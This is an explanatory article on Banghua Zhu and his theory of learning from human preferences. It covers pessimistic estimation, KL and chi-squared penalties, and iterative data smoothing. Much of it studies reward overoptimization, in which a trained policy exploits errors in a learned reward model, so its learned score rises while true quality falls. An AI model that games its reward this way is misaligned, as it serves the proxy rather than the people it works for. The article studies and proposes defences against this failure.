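# Banghua Zhu on the theory of learning from human preferences and on reward overoptimization

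## Who Banghua Zhu is, and the idea of pessimism he began with (to 2022)

Banghua Zhu is a statistician and machine-learning researcher who studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models to give answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns from their choices to give any answer a score, called a reward, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Some kinds of answer appear thousands of times in the comparison data, and others appear once or never. Much of Zhu's work is about how far anyone can trust a reward learned from such data, and what a training method should do where there is little data.

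Zhu earned a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua University in 2018 and a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2024, according to Jiang in *Nvidia taps 2 young Chinese AI experts to strengthen research*. Michael I. Jordan and Jiantao Jiao supervised his doctorate, and both later wrote papers on RLHF with him. In 2023, while still a student, he co-founded Nexusflow with Jiao to build AI agents for businesses. The two joined the chip maker Nvidia in June 2025, Zhu as a principal research scientist on Nemotron, its family of AI models. zhangxinyue (2025), in *Chinese AI Talent in Spotlight as Nvidia and Meta Escalate Talent War*, wrote that Nvidia "appears to have quietly acquired" Nexusflow. Jiang describes a hiring and mentions no purchase, so the acquisition is best treated as unconfirmed.

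Zhu also holds a post at the University of Washington. His department profile, UW ECE's *Banghua Zhu*, lists him as an assistant professor, though the biography on the same page still calls him "incoming" and says he starts in autumn 2025. Jiang, relying on LinkedIn, dates the start a year earlier. He has certainly started, since Bernie H. Zhu, a doctoral student at the university, names him as adviser. His newest position is at RadixArk, a company he founded with Ying Sheng to build software for training and running large models. It launched in May 2026 with $100 million in seed funding. The 2026 summit programme of SGLang (2026), the open-source project on which the company builds, lists him as RadixArk's co-founder and chief technology officer.

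Outside RLHF, he has written on robust statistics, generative adversarial networks (data generators that train against a rival network), incentives in contract design, watermarks for detecting machine-written text, and caching to reduce the computation needed to serve models. The work on robust statistics and adversarial networks also deals with unreliable data, specifically what an estimator can recover when outliers corrupt part of the sample.

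### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and that developers have usually tuned further on example answers written by people. Annotators then compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, on these choices to give preferred answers higher scores. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy, meaning the rule that picks an action (here an answer) in each situation (here a prompt).

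To get from choices to numbers, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which dates from the 1950s. It supposes that each answer has a true reward r, and that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB)).

If A's reward is 3 and B's is 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Rewards of 103 and 102 give the same 73%, because only the gap matters. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%.

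Developers work backwards from the observed choices to the rewards that make those choices most probable, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). Suppose A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B. The estimated gap is then log(73/27), almost exactly 1. With only ten comparisons, the estimate is much less reliable. Even if the true gap is 1, A will fail to win a majority about one time in ten, and the reward model will learn that the answers are equal or that B is better. The estimate is a single number in both cases, and developers can't tell from it alone how reliable it is.

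Two things can then go wrong. In reward overfitting, the reward model's loss on comparisons outside its training set rises as training continues, because the model has started to fit noise in the labels, such as one annotator's odd choice between two answers that nobody else compared. Reward overoptimization happens in the last step of RLHF. The learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, because training has pushed the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates.

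The standard precaution is to keep the policy near its starting point. KL divergence measures the distance as the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. If a model at first gave two answers equally often and now gives the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37. If it now gives only the first, the divergence is 0.69. Developers subtract some multiple of this figure from the learned reward during training. This penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, whether or not the data support the move.

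### Why the highest average is a bad guide

Zhu's first major work on learning from limited data came two years before his theorems on RLHF and did not involve human preferences. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), Rashidinejad, Zhu, Cong Ma, Jiao and Stuart Russell, all at Berkeley, studied offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed record of situations, actions and rewards and must choose a policy without trying anything new. Medicine and driving are typical uses, since experimenting on patients or in traffic could hurt people.

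The simplest case is a bandit, a decision problem with a single choice among options called arms. The obvious rule, choosing the arm with the highest average reward in the record, can fail when an arm has been tried only a few times. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm 2 gives 1 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise, so arm 1 is twice as good on average. If the record contains 99 tries of arm 1 and one try of arm 2, there is a one in four chance that the single try gave 1, in which case the rule picks arm 2.

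The failure gets worse with more arms. If the record has ten arms like arm 2, each tried once, the chance that at least one of them shows a perfect average is 94%. A bigger dataset doesn't fix this if it always leaves some arms barely tried. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that for every sample size of 500 or more, there is a bandit in which the best arm makes up over 90% of the expected data and the highest-average rule still loses nearly 0.3 in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

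Their remedy is to score each arm by a low but plausible estimate of its worth, a principle that researchers in the field call pessimism. The rule takes the arm's average and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of tries grows:

penalty = √( log(2K/δ) / (2n) ),

where K is the number of arms, n is how often the arm appears in the record, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimates mislead. An arm that never appears gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The result is a lower confidence bound, and the learner picks the arm whose bound is highest. With δ set to one over the sample size, as in the main theorem, the unlucky record above comes out like this:

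| Arm | True mean | Tries | Observed average | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 | −0.73 |

Arm 1 easily comes out ahead. Arm 2 could come out ahead only if every one of its about seven tries gave a reward, and the chance of that for an arm this poor is 1 in 16,384.

### What the data have to cover

The penalty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a bounded quantity is likely to be from its true mean. With high probability, every arm's true mean is within one penalty of its observed average. When this holds, the chosen arm's true mean is at least its score. The rule picks the arm with the highest score, so that score is at least the best arm's score, which is at least the best arm's true mean minus twice its penalty. The learner therefore loses at most twice the best arm's penalty.

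The bound no longer includes the penalties on the other arms, so what matters is how often the best arm appears in the record. Having almost no data on arm 2 does no harm, because ignorance about a bad arm only lowers its score. The same argument works for any other arm one would like to match. If the record lacks the best arm altogether, the learner can still do nearly as well as the best of the arms that the record covers well.

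Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this coverage with a number, C*. For each pair of situation and action, they divide how often the pair comes up under the best policy by how often it appears in the data, and C* is the largest of these ratios. In a bandit, C* is one over the best arm's share of the data, so it is about 1.01 in the example. Much earlier theory required a bound on the same ratio for every possible policy, including the one that always picks arm 2, for which the ratio is 100. Pessimism suits records made by people trying to do a job well because it only requires the data to cover one good policy, which is a far weaker condition. The learner doesn't need to know C*, which can't be computed without knowing the best policy.

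Others had used this kind of caution before 2021. Rashidinejad and colleagues cite a similar algorithm by Jin and colleagues from 2020 and several practical methods built on the same intuition. Rashidinejad's group added an analysis of how the error depends on what the data contains, which can range from pure expert demonstrations to a mixture of good and bad actions.

The two ends of that range had separate theories. Given only expert data, a learner can copy the expert, and the error falls like 1/N, where N is the number of samples. Given data spread over all actions, the error usually falls like 1/√N. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much data at the first rate and a hundred times as much at the second.

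Pessimism connects the two in contextual bandits, where the learner sees a situation, acts once and collects a reward. A language model answering a single prompt fits this description, with the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as the action. For S situations, with S at least 2, the error is of the order of

√( S(C* − 1) / N ) + S/N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Take ten situations and 10,000 samples. With pure expert data C* is 1, the first term vanishes, and the formula gives 0.001. At C* = 1.1 it gives 0.011, and at C* = 2 about 0.033. Even a small admixture of other actions costs a good deal, but the change is gradual, and the same algorithm handles the whole range without knowing which kind of data it has. Rashidinejad and colleagues also proved that no method can do better in the worst case, again up to logarithms.

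The S/N term comes from situations in which the best action never appears in the record, so the learner has nothing to go on. The square-root term comes from situations in which other actions appear about as often as the best one, and these carry a total weight of roughly C* − 1. Slow, statistical learning is needed only in these situations, because where the best action dominates the record, its penalty is so much smaller than the others' that the rule almost always picks it, whatever the averages are.

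### Where pessimism falls short

In a bandit with only one situation, if the best arm accounts for more than half the data, picking the arm that appears most often, regardless of rewards, works better than pessimism. For example, if each of 100 samples has a 0.8 probability of being the best arm, this rule's expected loss is below one part in a billion, while the guarantee for pessimism shrinks only like 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. The pessimistic rule behaves more like this one as its penalty grows, and more like picking the arm with the highest average reward as the penalty shrinks. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single penalty setting gives the best rate both when the best arm makes up more than half the data and when it doesn't.

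That is not a reason to copy in general. With two or more situations, the most-tried rule can fail however much data it has, because the bad actions may all be concentrated in a few situations and outnumber the good ones there. At C* = 1.1, its loss can stay at 0.1 or more, while the pessimistic learner keeps improving with more data.

The theory was incomplete for problems with many steps, which are harder because each action changes the situations that follow, so errors in judging later steps feed back into earlier ones. For near-perfect expert data and for clearly mixed data, the 2021 analysis gives upper and lower bounds that match apart from a factor that depends on how far ahead the learner must plan. With a horizon of about ten steps, the guarantee could require a hundred times more data than the theoretical minimum. For data between these two kinds, the bounds also differ in how they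 depend on C*. The authors conjectured that pessimism is optimal there too and attributed the gap to their method of proof, but they could confirm the conjecture only in a small three-step example.

The more serious obstacle for RLHF is the form of the data. The penalty formula requires a count of how often each action appears, but a language model can write so many different answers that nearly every count is zero or one. The formula also requires a numerical reward for each action, but annotators only choose the better of two answers. A thousand comparisons of A with B don't show whether either is better than C, so coverage has to mean coverage of differences between answers, which is how Zhu, Jordan and Jiao treated it in their 2023 theorems.

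## Why an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy (2023)

A reward model can be accurate on the kinds of comparison in its training data and still give its highest score to a bad answer. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that this can happen no matter how many comparisons people make, and that pessimism prevents it in a simple class of problems.

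In that class, d numbers called features describe each answer to each prompt. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner must estimate the weights. The features are known and fixed, as if developers froze every layer of a language model except the last. OpenAI trained the other layers too in InstructGPT, the 2022 model that Zhu and colleagues took as their example. The features and the weights have bounded length, so rewards stay within a fixed range. The weights also sum to zero. People choose between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, or rank several according to its extension, the Plackett-Luce model.

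Because rewards are linear in the answers' features, a comparison of A with B also gives information about every other pair whose features differ in the same way. The learner can therefore judge answers that nobody has compared, which avoids the problem that almost every answer appears in the data once or never.

### What the error bound covers

For each comparison, let x be the difference between the two answers' features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate satisfies

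√( average of ((θ̂ − θ) · x)² ) ≤ (C/γ) √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where θ is the true list of weights, θ̂ the estimate, n the number of comparisons and C a constant. (The full version has an extra term for data that miss some directions altogether.) The left side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap between two answers. Earlier work on comparison data had similar bounds.

The factor γ is the variance of a single choice when the reward gap is as large as the assumptions allow. 1/γ is about 9.5 if rewards lie between −1 and 1, and about 57 if they lie between −2 and 2. When one answer is far better than another, people nearly always pick it, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

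The average on the left runs over the pairs in the data, so if only one comparison in 10,000 bears on some feature, a large error in that feature's weight hardly changes it.

### Four actions and one unlucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues built an example with a single prompt, four actions and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Suppose the first feature marks a long answer and the second marks an answer that cites a source. The third feature is zero for every action, and its weight only makes the weights sum to zero.

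| Action | Illustration | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | long, with source | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | long, no source | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | short, no source | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | short, with source | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Annotators make n comparisons, one between actions 2 and 3 and all the others between actions 1 and 2. They never see action 4, which is the best. Actions 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so comparing them repeatedly gives a good estimate of that feature's weight. The only evidence about the first feature's weight is the single comparison between actions 2 and 3.

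Action 2 wins that comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. If it does, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, so only the limit on the length of the weight vector (2 in this example) keeps the estimate finite. If the second weight is estimated exactly, the estimate of the first is 1.36 instead of −1, and the four estimated rewards are 1.46, 1.36, 0 and 0.1. A learner who trusts these estimates picks action 1 and loses 1.0 compared with action 4. If noise makes the estimate of the second weight negative, the learner picks action 2 and loses 1.1.

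More data of the same kind can't help, since every new comparison is between actions 1 and 2. For large n, the expected loss is about 0.27. The theorem gives a lower figure, 0.1, because its proof counts only some of the bad cases. The theorem covers every n above 1, but the written proof covers only n above 500. This gap is harmless because any positive estimate of the first weight ranks action 1 above action 4, and even in small samples the unlucky comparison produces a positive estimate more than 97% of the time.

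This reward model is accurate by the measure in the error bound. At n = 10,000, an error of 2.36 in the first weight contributes only 0.024 to the typical error. The problem comes mostly from treating one noisy label as correct, which Zhu's 2024 method, iterative data smoothing, is designed to avoid.

### The pessimistic estimate

Zhu and colleagues' remedy starts from the same maximum likelihood estimate. The learner collects all the weights that the error bound leaves plausible, scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of them gives it, and picks the policy with the highest score. With linear rewards the lowest value has a formula:

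score = θ̂ · (φ − v) − f √( (φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v) ).

Here φ is the average feature vector of the policy's answers, v is a reference vector, f is the right side of the error bound, and Σ is the average of x xᵀ over the data. Σ is large in directions that the comparisons in the data often cover, so the penalty is small there.

The reference vector is needed because comparisons give information only about differences between actions. If two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first feature, so without a reference the penalty on both could be enormous. Subtracting (1, 0) from each removes the first feature, which cancels in the comparison anyway. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

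In the four-action example, we use n = 10,000 and the unlucky estimates above. The reference is action 3's features, and f = 3/√n = 0.03, where the 3 is chosen for illustration.

| Action | Estimated reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The learner chooses action 4 even though no comparison included it. Action 4 differs from action 3 exactly as action 1 differs from action 2, so 9,999 comparisons help estimate its value. The penalties on actions 1 and 2 stay at about 3 however large n gets, because only one comparison informs the first weight. With n = 100, action 4's penalty would be 0.3, and the learner would choose action 3 instead and lose 0.1.

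The loss is at most twice the penalty on the best policy, as in Zhu's 2021 work on bandits. For action 4, the square-root term in the penalty is √(n/(n − 1)), which is nearly 1, so the loss shrinks like 1/√n.

Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better. If Λ is the largest value that the square-root term may take for the best policy, then any method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem, given more than six features and enough data. Their hard case has many prompts with three answers each. For each prompt, the learner has to work out which of two answers is best, but one of the two appears in only a small share of the comparisons. The upper and lower bounds depend on d, n and Λ in the same way, but the upper bound also has a factor of 1/γ, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Zhu and colleagues thank Kihui Lee for finding mistakes in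 an early version of this proof.

In simulations of the four-action example, with sample sizes from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size, the error in the estimated weights shrank as predicted. The policy that maximized the estimated reward still performed poorly, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell toward zero.

### Learning from whole rankings

Annotators often rank several answers at once, which is quicker than judging every pair separately. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best of all K answers, then the best of those left, and so on. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, annotators pick the highest-reward answer first with probability 0.67 and then the better of the remaining two with probability 0.73, so they produce the correct ranking 49% of the time.

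One way to learn from such data is to maximise the probability of the full rankings. InstructGPT's developers instead split each ranking into all its pairs, 6 for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9, and fitted the Bradley-Terry-Luce model as if each pair were a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues showed that both estimates converge to the true weights. Splitting works because, under Plackett-Luce, the chance that A ranks above B equals the Bradley-Terry-Luce probability, whatever other answers are in the list.

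But splitting wastes some information. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, yet the split estimate treats that third result as independent evidence. The full-ranking estimate weights the evidence correctly and has lower variance in large samples, provided people rank as the model assumes.

The error bounds for a fixed number of samples instead favor the pairwise estimate. The bound for full rankings has an extra factor of K², which is 81 for nine answers, but Zhu and his coauthors attribute this to a loose proof. Their simulations support that explanation. With random three-dimensional features and n from 10 to 500 samples, both errors fell, and the full-ranking estimate had the smaller error as n grew. Its advantage was larger at K = 9 than at K = 4. Zhu later trained the reward models for Starling, an open language model, on rankings of this kind.

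The paper also extends the theory to problems with many steps. If people compare two whole sequences of actions, the same bounds hold with the features added up along each sequence. The guarantee for the policy, however, assumes that the learner knows how actions change the situation. If people compare single actions by their long-run value, Zhu and his coauthors leave open how to add pessimism when coverage is poor. In inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner sees only what an expert did, they treat the expert's behaviour as a choice among all possible sequences. This gave the first bound on how much data the maximum-entropy version of the method needs, but the bound grows with the number of possible sequences, which can be huge.

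### Beyond linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues proved much less about neural reward models, whose features aren't fixed. For a nonlinear reward, their bound gains a term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as its parameters change, and this term doesn't shrink as n grows. They could show that the true parameters minimise the loss given unlimited data, but not how quickly an estimate approaches them. The pessimistic algorithm is also hard to run on a neural network, because it needs the whole set of plausible reward models.

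As substitutes, they proposed existing approximations from offline reinforcement learning and the KL penalty that InstructGPT's developers had already used. The penalty keeps the policy near the original model, and they reasoned that this also keeps it within the range that the data cover. They wrote that their analysis "supplies a theoretical rationale for such regularization terms".

### Whether a KL penalty is pessimistic enough

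Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak. They base part of their case on the 2023 paper, which they cite as showing that two standard training methods, PPO and DPO, need data that cover every possible policy. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. But the four-action theorem assumes a learner that takes the highest-scoring action, with no KL penalty, and Zhu and colleagues listed the full fine-tuning procedure among their open questions.

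Huang and colleagues' own examples are better evidence. In one, the original model gives answer 0 50% of the time, answers 1 and 2 0.5% of the time each, and answer 3 the remaining 49%. Answer 0 is worth 0.5 and answer 3 is worth 0. One of answers 1 and 2 is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, but the learner isn't told which. If people compare 100 pairs of the model's answers, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears, and the reward model may then give the wrong one the higher reward.

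With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. At β = 0.1, the worthless answer's probability rises from 0.5% to 60%, and the average true reward falls from about 0.26 to 0.20. Doubling β lowers that probability to 10% and raises the average true reward to about 0.42, so this example alone doesn't show that a KL penalty is inadequate. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that, in which DPO fails at every β.

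Their alternative adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is essentially the average ratio of new to old probability under the new policy. In the example, with β still at 0.1, this penalty keeps the probability of the worthless answer to about 3%. Moving all probability to an answer that the original model gives once in 10,000 tries produces a KL divergence of 9.2 but an average ratio of 10,000. The amount of data needed to judge such an answer also grows with the ratio. Huang and colleagues proved that a reward model's error under the new policy is at most about its error on the data times the square root of the average ratio. The chi-squared penalty therefore tracks the uncertainty that pessimism is supposed to penalize, and it doesn't require rewards to be linear.

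They tested the resulting method, χPO, on summarising Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o as the judge. At a standard setting (β = 0.05, one pass through the data), χPO won 56.5% of comparisons against a baseline and DPO won 55.8%, no real difference. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.005) and one pass, χPO won 50.6% and DPO 14.7%. This is one small model on one task, but DPO's win rate fell sharply where the theory predicts, when the penalty was weak or training was long.

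Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, also find the KL term in DPO insufficient. Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. DPO can fit it by giving B zero probability, and its loss doesn't then prevent it from giving half the probability to a worse answer C. They instead pick the policy that does best against an adversarial reward model, which rates the policy as low as it can while still fitting the comparisons. Under certain conditions, this amounts to adding an ordinary imitation loss to DPO, computed on the preferred answers, which is easy to do.

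One of those conditions is a form of convexity, which linear rewards satisfy. Huang and colleagues say that large language models don't satisfy it, and they proved that without it the combined loss can fail in the same way as DPO. They also found that data covering only the best policy may not be enough for any learner if people's preferences don't follow a Bradley-Terry model, for example because people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

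Theoretical results from 2025 and 2026 are more favourable to KL regularization, partly because they use an easier goal, which is to maximise the reward minus the KL penalty instead of the true reward alone. The error can then fall like 1/n instead of 1/√n. In bandits, according to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), methods without pessimism reach this rate only if the data cover every policy or the error bound includes a factor exponential in 1/β. Pessimistic methods reach it without either condition. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) extends the fast rate to problems with several steps and concludes that pessimism isn't necessary for it, but its bound also includes a factor exponential in 1/β. For a single step with β = 0.1, that factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

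This suggests that Zhu and colleagues' remark was right for strong penalties but not for weak ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best KL-penalised policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 but 22,000 at β = 0.1. With the chi-squared penalty, the limit is on the order of 1 + 1/β, which is 2 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1. Andrew Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proved that data from the original model can be enough, with no further assumption about coverage, when β is at least 1.4 times the effective number of steps. Even then, the method adds a pessimistic penalty, and in a one-step problem with a β that large, training can do little more than double the probability of any answer.

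## Iterative data smoothing against overfitting and overoptimization (2024)

Zhu's next paper on reward learning set out to explain two observations from practice. The first is that the reward model in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), tended to overfit after a single epoch, or pass through the data. OpenAI thought this was partly because comparisons from the same labelling task are closely related. When people rank nine answers, each answer is in eight pairs, so one pass over the shuffled pairs trains the model on it eight times.

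The second is a measurement of overoptimization by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model and scored the results with the large one. They used both PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one.

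The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the true reward followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)  PPO: d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Under best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. A KL penalty only had the effect of stopping early, with no gain in true reward at a given distance.

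### The three-arm example

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) traced both observations to the use of cross-entropy loss on data in which some comparisons are very rare. They credit John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, with the idea of reproducing both problems in a bandit.

Their bandit has three arms with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare arms 1 and 2 a thousand times, and arms 1 and 3 once. Arm 3 wins its only comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the maximum likelihood estimate makes arm 3 infinitely better than arm 1, because this example, unlike the four-action one of 2023, doesn't bound the rewards. If arm 1 wins, the estimate makes arm 1 infinitely better, which is also wrong, because arm 3 would win 27% of any further comparisons. The loss on new comparisons therefore grows without limit in both cases, but the policy is bad only if arm 3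 wins. Each epoch of training widens the estimated gap a little, so the harm appears late.

Zhu and colleagues proved that for every n above 500 there is a three-armed problem where, with probability at least 0.09, the excess loss is arbitrarily large and the final policy loses the full reward of 1. The 0.09 comes from a 0.36 chance that the rare pair appears exactly once and a 0.26 chance that the wrong arm then wins that comparison. With more arms like arm 3, the probability of an arbitrarily large loss approaches 1.

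The example also produces the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. Under a KL penalty, the best policy's probability for each arm is again the original probability times exp(λ × learned reward), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where λ is one over the penalty's weight. With invented numbers, suppose the original policy picks arm 1 49.5% of the time, arm 2 49.5% and arm 3 1%, and reward training stopped at learned rewards of 1, 0 and 5, respectively.

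| λ | KL divergence | Probability of arm 3 | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 2.64 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4.43 | 0.98 | 4.92 | 0.02 |

At first the policy mostly moves from arm 2 to arm 1, which is correct. Arm 3 starts out too rare to matter, but its weight grows like exp(5λ) and soon exceeds the others.

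### Why stopping early helps, and what smoothing adds

Developers had dealt with overfitting by stopping after an epoch or two. Zhu and colleagues showed why this works in a bandit. If all arms start with equal rewards, one gradient step gives each arm a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the unlucky version of the example, this difference is typically 461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and 1 for arm 3. An arm with few comparisons can't have a large difference, so arm 1 gets the highest reward.

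But wins minus losses is a crude measure. An arm that wins 5,500 of 10,000 comparisons scores 1,000, while one that wins 450 of 500 scores only 400. More training would correct this, but it would also let the rare comparisons do their damage. Iterative data smoothing (IDS) is meant to allow the longer training without the damage. It makes two updates in each epoch:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α ∇L(θ(t); y(t))

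yᵢ(t+1) = (1 − β) yᵢ(t) + β pᵢ(t+1).

The first is ordinary training, where θ is the reward model's parameters, L is the cross-entropy loss and α is the step size. In the second, yᵢ is the label of comparison i, which starts at 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost, and pᵢ is the updated model's probability that the first answer wins. Suppose the label is 1, the model's probability is 0.6 and β is 0.7. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The model can fit that label exactly with a reward gap of 0.94, whereas it would need an infinite gap to fit a label of 1.

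IDS depends on rewards and labels changing at different speeds. The reward gap between two arms changes at a rate of about α times that pair's share of the data, while every label changes at rate β. For a pair that people compare often, the rewards come to match the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. For a rare pair, the labels move toward the model's initial indifference before the rewards have changed much. IDS therefore learns the common comparisons and largely ignores the rare ones, without the confidence interval that pessimistic MLE needs.

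### The experiments

Zhu and colleagues first tested IDS on the hard bandit, with 60 comparisons and either 10 or 20 arms, setting α to 0.01 and β to 0.001. Under both maximum likelihood and its pessimistic version, the loss on the true preference distribution eventually rose, and the policy overoptimized. Under IDS, the loss fell until it levelled off, and the policy reached the best reward. Pessimism probably failed because the rewards had no upper limit here, so a finite penalty couldn't offset an estimate growing toward infinity. The plots are weak evidence because they come from a single random seed, and the outcome depends on the results of a few rare comparisons.

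The neural experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, a collection of human comparisons between chatbot answers. As in Gao's design, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human labels with labels from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, but they drew these labels at random from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. They trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using α = 10⁻⁵ and β = 0.7, and then trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO.

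Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss under IDS kept falling until it converged. For each method, the reward model with the lowest validation loss was then used to train a policy. The true reward declined within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the IDS model. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, the two reward models differed less in loss and accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly. The paper reports these results as curves, without a table of gains.

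Choosing the best checkpoint for both methods makes the comparison fairer, because the ordinary reward model also had the benefit of early stopping. But IDS had further help from returning to the best checkpoint at the end of every epoch, which Zhu and colleagues found useful because one round of bad labels could hurt the model.

### How far the theory supports the method

The main theorem concerns a single pair of arms. If the first arm won a share μ of their n comparisons, then after training for time T the model's probability differs from μ by at most the larger of

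2(1 − exp(−βT)) and exp(−μ(1 − μ)αnT).

The theorem's bound is useful only if βT is small, which means the labels have hardly changed. With the bandit's β of 0.001, the first term is 0.19 after 100 epochs. With the β of 0.7 used in the neural runs, it is 1.007 after one epoch. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those runs.

At β = 0.7 the original labels also lose influence quickly, keeping 30% of their weight after one update, 9% after two and under 1% after four. If the model's predictions change little between epochs, the original labels have about as much total influence as they would in 1.4 epochs of ordinary training. The neural version of IDS is therefore close to a gradual form of early stopping, and the two-speed argument doesn't explain why it did better than ordinary early stopping.

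Zhu and colleagues also proved that their equations have only one resting point, at which the model gives both arms the same reward. If this were also true of the algorithm, IDS would eventually lose everything it had learned, so it would work only if training stopped in time. Their second version avoids this by weighting each comparison by the model's confidence in its label. The true rewards are a resting point of that version, but in preliminary experiments it overfitted and did worse than the first.

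However, the equations don't match the algorithm as written. They give the label y to every comparison the first arm won and 1 − y to every one it lost. If the model predicts that the first arm wins with probability 0.73, then as y moves toward 0.73, the label on the losses moves toward 0.27. The algorithm's rule instead moves all the labels toward 0.73. Under that rule, nothing changes once every label equals the model's probability, whatever the rewards are, so indifference is not the only point where the updates can stop.

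The algorithm's actual behaviour in a bandit is simpler. The difference between labels and predictions moves the rewards one way and the labels the other, so the amount by which the labels have shifted is always proportional to the rewards learned so far. With small steps and rewards that start at zero, this makes the change in the rewards equal to

−α ∇L(r; original labels) − βr.

That is ordinary training with weight decay, a standard precaution that adds a constant pull toward zero. In the unlucky three-arm example, with β set to a hundredth of α, the rewards settle at 0.46, −0.52 and 0.06, and the label of the misleading comparison falls from 1 to 0.40. IDS therefore solves the problem it was built for without needing training to be stopped early. But in a bandit, weight decay would do the same, and the paper doesn't compare the two. The equivalence doesn't extend to neural networks,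 whose features change during training, or to a β as large as 0.7.

### Variance or bias

In the three-arm example, overoptimization comes from variance, meaning the chance outcomes of a few rare comparisons. Zhu and colleagues concede that bias may contribute too. A biased reward model, such as one that has learned to reward length, makes errors that more data of the same kind wouldn't remove.

Gao's experiment is evidence that overoptimization has causes other than label noise. The large model always chose the answer with the higher score, so no answer could win a comparison by luck, yet the true reward still rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to optimised answers being unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length,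 and the policy will then write answers far longer than any in the data.

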